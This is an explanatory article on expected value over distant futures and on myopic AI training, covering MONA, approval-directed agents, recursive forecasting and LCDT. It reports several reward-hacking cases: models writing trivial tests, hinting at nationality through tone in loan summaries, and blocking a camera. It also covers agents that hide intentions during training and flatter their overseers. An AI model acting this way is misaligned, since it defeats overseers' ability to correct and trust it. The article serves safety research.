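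Because estimates move towards the average, μ, which need not be zero, uncertainty can also make an agent too optimistic. If μ is 1 and an event is really worth −1, the agent's average estimate is 0 when the event is ten years away and 0.5 when it is 30 years away. Ordinary discounting can't make an agent mistake a distant harm for a benefit, as this agent would on average.

The formula also assumes that the spread of true values, σᵤ², is the same at every distance. If later events can be much better or worse, perhaps because they affect more people, the weight falls more slowly. If the spread grows as fast as the error, the weight doesn't fall at all. The agent must also know the average and the spread in advance, and Greaves's complex cases make it doubtful that the agent can.

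### When the future has no expected value

Even a patient agent with a probability for every possible future may be unable to calculate an expected value. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes one toss the player wins 2, if it takes two the player loses 2, if it takes three the player wins 8/3, if it takes four the player loses 4, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

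1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum of the terms approaches 0.69. If we take two positive terms for each negative one, the sum approaches 1.04. Other orders can give any total, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the real future may have the same problem, at least for people who add up the value of all lives, whenever they are lived. In Wilkinson's model, civilisation spreads through space in clusters, each of which may die out or found new ones. The expansion of the universe eventually separates the clusters so completely that no disaster can reach them all. Very long futures are then unlikely, but not unlikely enough to offset their size. In Wilkinson's simplified distribution, futures at least 100 times as large are only about ten times less likely. Increasingly large good futures therefore add more and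 more to the expected value, while equally large bad ones subtract more and more, so the sum does not converge.

The model is speculative, but if it has any probability above zero of being correct, the future as a whole has no expected value. A limit on how much value the universe can hold might avoid this problem. MacAskill and Assadi note that current physics seems to allow only finitely many arrangements of the matter and energy we could ever reach. Wilkinson considers the related objection that endless growth may be impossible, and replies that we don't know that it is.

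If Wilkinson is right, no option has more expected utility than any other. The premise that nothing could yield more expected utility than the target quantity is then true of every target, so it gives no reason to choose one target over another. To rank options, we need a theory that can compare them without expected values.

One such theory, Relative Expectation Theory, compares the worst outcomes of two options with each other, then the next worst, and so on up to the best, and averages the differences. Suppose someone can save a child's life now without changing the probabilities of what happens in the distant future. Saving the child improves every outcome by the same amount, so it is better. An agent can therefore still choose by near-term effects when all the options leave the distant prospects the same. But the theory cannot rank two options when one of them changes the probability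 that humanity survives.

Wilkinson shows that another extension, Invariant Value Theory, can handle those choices too. Under this theory, we leave out equally unlikely extremes at the top and bottom of the range, calculate the expected difference between the options, and see how it changes as we leave out less and less. The theory breaks the rule that mixing two options with the same third option should never change which is better. People who want to keep this rule can instead use a utility function in which very large gains and losses count for progressively less, so that the sum converges, but they must then give up risk neutrality.

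Invariant Value Theory also implies that, if the distant future in Wilkinson's model is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability of reaching it, however small, is better than any finite benefit today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory implies this. Under such a theory, an agent could safely choose by near effects only when all its options affect the prospects of the distant future in the same way.

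## AI agents designed to look one step ahead

Most agents that maximise the immediate outcome do so to save effort, but some AI safety researchers want to build agents that ignore the future by design. Money, allies and freedom from supervision are useful for almost any later goal, but an agent that scores each action only by its immediate outcome has no later goal to use them for. It also has less reason to deceive anyone. A dishonest employee who behaves well for a trial year in order to steal more afterwards gives up a gain now for a bigger one later. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes deception by AI systems as the same kind of trade.

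### How much each decision counts each reward

In 2019, the researcher Abram Demski proposed describing an agent's short-sightedness by how much weight it gives each reward when making each decision. Suppose an assistant makes four decisions, each followed by a reward. The first two are in one conversation and the last two are in another. The table shows the weights the assistant gives the four rewards when making decisions 1 and 3.

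| Objective | Decision 1 | Decision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely myopic | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Episodically myopic | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Not myopic | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

An absolutely myopic agent follows an immediate-outcome rule. An episodically myopic agent counts every reward in the current episode, a self-contained stretch such as a conversation or a game, so it can plan far ahead within that episode. For example, a chess program that cares only about the current game may give up its queen for a checkmate twelve moves later, but it never loses one game to make the next one easier. Power can be useful to such an agent for as long as the episode lasts, which could be a month.

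Demski calls an objective myopic when the weights it gives to rewards depend on which decision the agent is making, because the agent's decisions can then conflict. Suppose that at decision 1 the agent can raise reward 1 by 1, but doing so lowers reward 2 by 10. An absolutely myopic agent counts only reward 1 at decision 1, so it does this. At decision 2 it counts only reward 2, and by that standard it should have refused.

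These definitions describe what an agent pursues, which may differ from what its trainers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a system rewarded only one step at a time could learn a longer-term aim that happened to score well at every step.

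### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

A purely short-sighted agent is little use for jobs like writing a book, where most steps bring no reward until the book is finished. In 2014, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would approve of most. The agent considers only how the overseer would judge its next action, and the overseer does any planning for the future.

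The training method MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) uses a similar idea. It adds the overseer's approval to each immediate reward and never credits an action with rewards that later actions earn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simple causal model, an agent trained in the ordinary way can gain by controlling any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can gain only by controlling the present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to tamper with later rewards, but it still has an incentive to flatter the overseer to win immediate approval.

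Ideal approval would equal the optimal continuation value. As with other estimates of that value, an inexact approval signal is good enough if reward plus approval ranks the action with the highest long-run value first in every state. But those long-run values have to measure what people want. If they measure the reward that trainers record, and that reward has a loophole, then ideal approval is high for actions that exploit the loophole, and MONA produces the same behaviour as ordinary training. The method is safer only where the overseer's judgement is closer than the recorded reward to what people want.

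An overseer can be useful without knowing the best plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert could finish the task from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better, because the expert may recognise a good step without having thought of it. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, likewise finds research proposals much easier to judge than to come up with (interview with Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*).

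### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. They looked for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want.

In the first setting, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

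After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA's measured score was lower overall, but its programs did better on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

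MONA doesn't reward a model for writing tests that make the program easier to write. But as Filan pointed out to Lindner, it doesn't penalise easy tests either, so a model that started out writing them might never stop. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, though nobody had instructed it to. The good result may therefore be partly due to this scoring tendency as well as to the short horizon.

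In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. In the invented data, the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while comparing income with expenses gave the right decision only 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

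With ordinary training, the model scored more than 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in two. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a corrected reward that counts the first box as 1 and any later box as −1. With this approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents with long horizons learned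 to block the camera. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned to block it.

### Where approval comes from, and what it costs

The overseer in the grid already knew the right answer, so its approval was exact. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this approval with the output of two simple statistical models trained on examples. One model estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability of cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares Heath's best run with figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

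| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or a cheating one.

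The cheating can return if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the success of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but it learned to convey nationality through tone because the copy responded to tone. They therefore recommend that overseers predict how useful an action will be without observing what it leads to. Even a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed the hint in a summary would bet on a high score and the overseer would see only the price.

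MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good step that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Filan is less sure that a MONA agent would fail to learn this move, because human commentators began to see its point once it was played. Some openings discovered by Go programs are harder cases, since people understood them only after following the next ten moves or so. Filan suggests training a Go program on the judgements of a strong amateur, to measure how far it could surpass that amateur.

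Designers can recover some performance by making each step longer, for instance an hour's work instead of a minute's. Lindner advises making steps as long as possible without giving the system time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. In early 2025, the MONA researchers recommended against using the method on the systems of the time because they thought people could still catch and correct most reward hacking.

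### Scoring each forecast by the next one

An overseer isn't the only possible source of foresight. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting* (2026), considers a model that cares only about rewards it will receive within about a month. If people ask it in August about an election in November, it has reason to write whatever will impress a reader in August. Arun proposes a chain of forecasts instead:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts the answer it will give on 7 September.
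2. On 7 September, it predicts the answer it will give on 7 October, and trainers use this to score the August answer.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election, and trainers use this to score the September answer.
4. On 7 November, the result arrives, and trainers use it to score the October forecast.

The October forecast should be honest because the model will soon be scored on it. The best answer in September is then a prediction of that honest forecast, and the best answer in August is a prediction of the September answer. Each later answer acts as a continuation value, so the model can pursue a three-month goal while optimising only one month ahead.

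Errors can build up along the chain. If each answer comes out two percentage points more optimistic than the one it predicts, the August answer is six points too high. Training can correct this, because each step exposes the error. The chain also depends on the developers keeping control of the rewards until the end, so it can't be trusted to forecast whether they will lose control. Arun proposes the scheme but reports no experiments.

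### A button that costs the next agent ten

An agent that cares only about its present reward may still act as if it cared about later rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. One would expect an absolutely myopic agent to press it. Designers want it to do so, because refusing means giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive agent does.

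Suppose nearly identical agents face the button one after another, and each knows this. An agent that treats its own choice as settling what similar agents choose expects 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses, since its predecessor will have pressed too, and 0 if it refrains, since its predecessor will have refrained too. It therefore refrains purely for the sake of its own present reward.

The agents don't have to be exact copies. If the predecessor makes the same choice with probability *q*, pressing is worth 1 − 10q and refraining is worth −10(1 − q). Refraining is better when *q* is above 0.55.

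An agent that follows causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes, so it presses the button. Its predecessor has already chosen, and nothing the agent does now can change that. So knowing what quantity an agent maximises isn't enough to predict whether it will act short-sightedly. One commenter on the post argued that common training methods, which reinforce individual actions, encourage agents to press. Selecting whole agents by their overall results might encourage them to refrain.

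An agent may also be unsure which step it is at. Suppose that pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses it. But an agent that assigns probability *p* to being past step 1,000 expects a reward of 1 − 10*p* from pressing, so it doesn't press when *p* is above 0.1. An AI system that can't tell whether it is still in training could reason in a similar way, and behave well because of what it might gain if it were already in use.

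### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

A short-sighted forecaster can manipulate people if its forecast affects the event it will be scored on. Suppose a model publicly forecasts whether a bank will survive the week. A forecast of failure starts a panic and comes true 99% of the time, while a forecast of survival comes true 95% of the time. A model that maximises its accuracy therefore forecasts failure. The model is still absolutely myopic, because it gives up no present reward for a later one.

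Arun describes a similar danger among AI companies. A model forecasts that competition will make most of them speed up their releases. Each company reads the forecast, decides that being the only cautious one is too risky, and speeds up. The forecast is accurate mainly because the companies read it. One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but trainers can check the answer only if they keep it secret.

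### An agent that ignores its effect on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT), which is meant to prevent deception by changing how an agent reasons about consequences. An ordinary causal agent traces the effects of its action through everything that follows, including other people's reactions. An LCDT agent does the same, but cuts the last link in any path that leads to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, so it assumes that its action won't change those decisions.

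Suppose an agent has one chance to misbehave in training and, if it behaves, another after deployment. It can't tell the two occasions apart. Misbehaving gives it 1 in training, where the overseer stops it, and 4 after deployment. If it always misbehaves, it gets 1. If it misbehaves with probability 5/8 on each occasion, it gets about 1.56 on average, so an agent that can plan over both occasions does better by sometimes hiding its intentions in training. An LCDT agent assumes that its actions can't affect what the overseer does. It therefore sees no benefit in waiting and always misbehaves, so its designers find out during training.

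LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking won't change what the person does. For the same reason, when a person will read its answers and give approval, the agent is indifferent between them, so LCDT doesn't work for approval-directed agents of that kind. The post suggests using LCDT to imitate people instead, since an agent can predict what someone would do and copy it without influencing anyone.

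The protection also depends on the agent recognising other agents. If it represents a person as a collection of nerves and muscles, and labels no part of that collection as an agent, it cuts no links and can plan to deceive that person. An agent with a slightly relaxed rule, which lets effects pass through one other decision before cutting them, still behaves deceptively in the post's test cases. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* doubted deliberately limited decision theories in general, arguing that making an AI system keep to one may be about as hard as giving it good goals.

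### Does short-sighted training make agents safer?

In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo argued against relying on myopic training. In one of his examples, retold by Filan, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and a person rates the paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. The book is going to be propaganda for AI, but the person either finds it persuasive or notices only that it would sell. The person therefore rewards the first step of a long plan that they would reject if they understood it. The agent considers only its immediate rating, but that rating already includes the person's estimate of how the book will turn out.

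The loan experiment with the fixed copy shows that this can happen when approval depends on results. Lindner accepts that the highest-scoring behaviour under MONA could include such a plan, but thinks training is unlikely to find it. Training changes a model gradually, and each change has to raise the score immediately. The first steps of a hidden plan usually look odd or pointless to an overseer, so they score worse than ordinary work.

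Filan responds with an example in which every small change does raise the score. An AI system that designs chemicals happens to produce a mildly intoxicating one. The overseer imagines feeling pleasantly woozy and approving of it later, so approves of it now. The next version is slightly stronger. Lindner concedes that the reply fails in this example, and traces the problem to the way the overseer forms the approval, which lets the later outcome affect the present score.

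Lindner and Filan disagree about how often an overseer can foresee that a result will look good without foreseeing the bad way it comes about. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to reward the first step, and one who foresees both will disapprove. The danger is an overseer who foresees only the good-looking result. Lindner expects this to be rare when a person thinks a plan through, though it could easily happen with a prediction market. Filan thinks delegation could cause it too, since someone might approve of setting up a company because it is instructed to make a profit, without being able to foresee how it will make one. Lindner has no general method for building approval that avoids this problem.

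Hiding the propaganda from the supervisor is only a partial solution. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, a supervisor who reads it may be persuaded, but one who doesn't is worse at predicting the book's effects. If the supervisor disapproves whenever they are unsure, the agent can take only steps whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.
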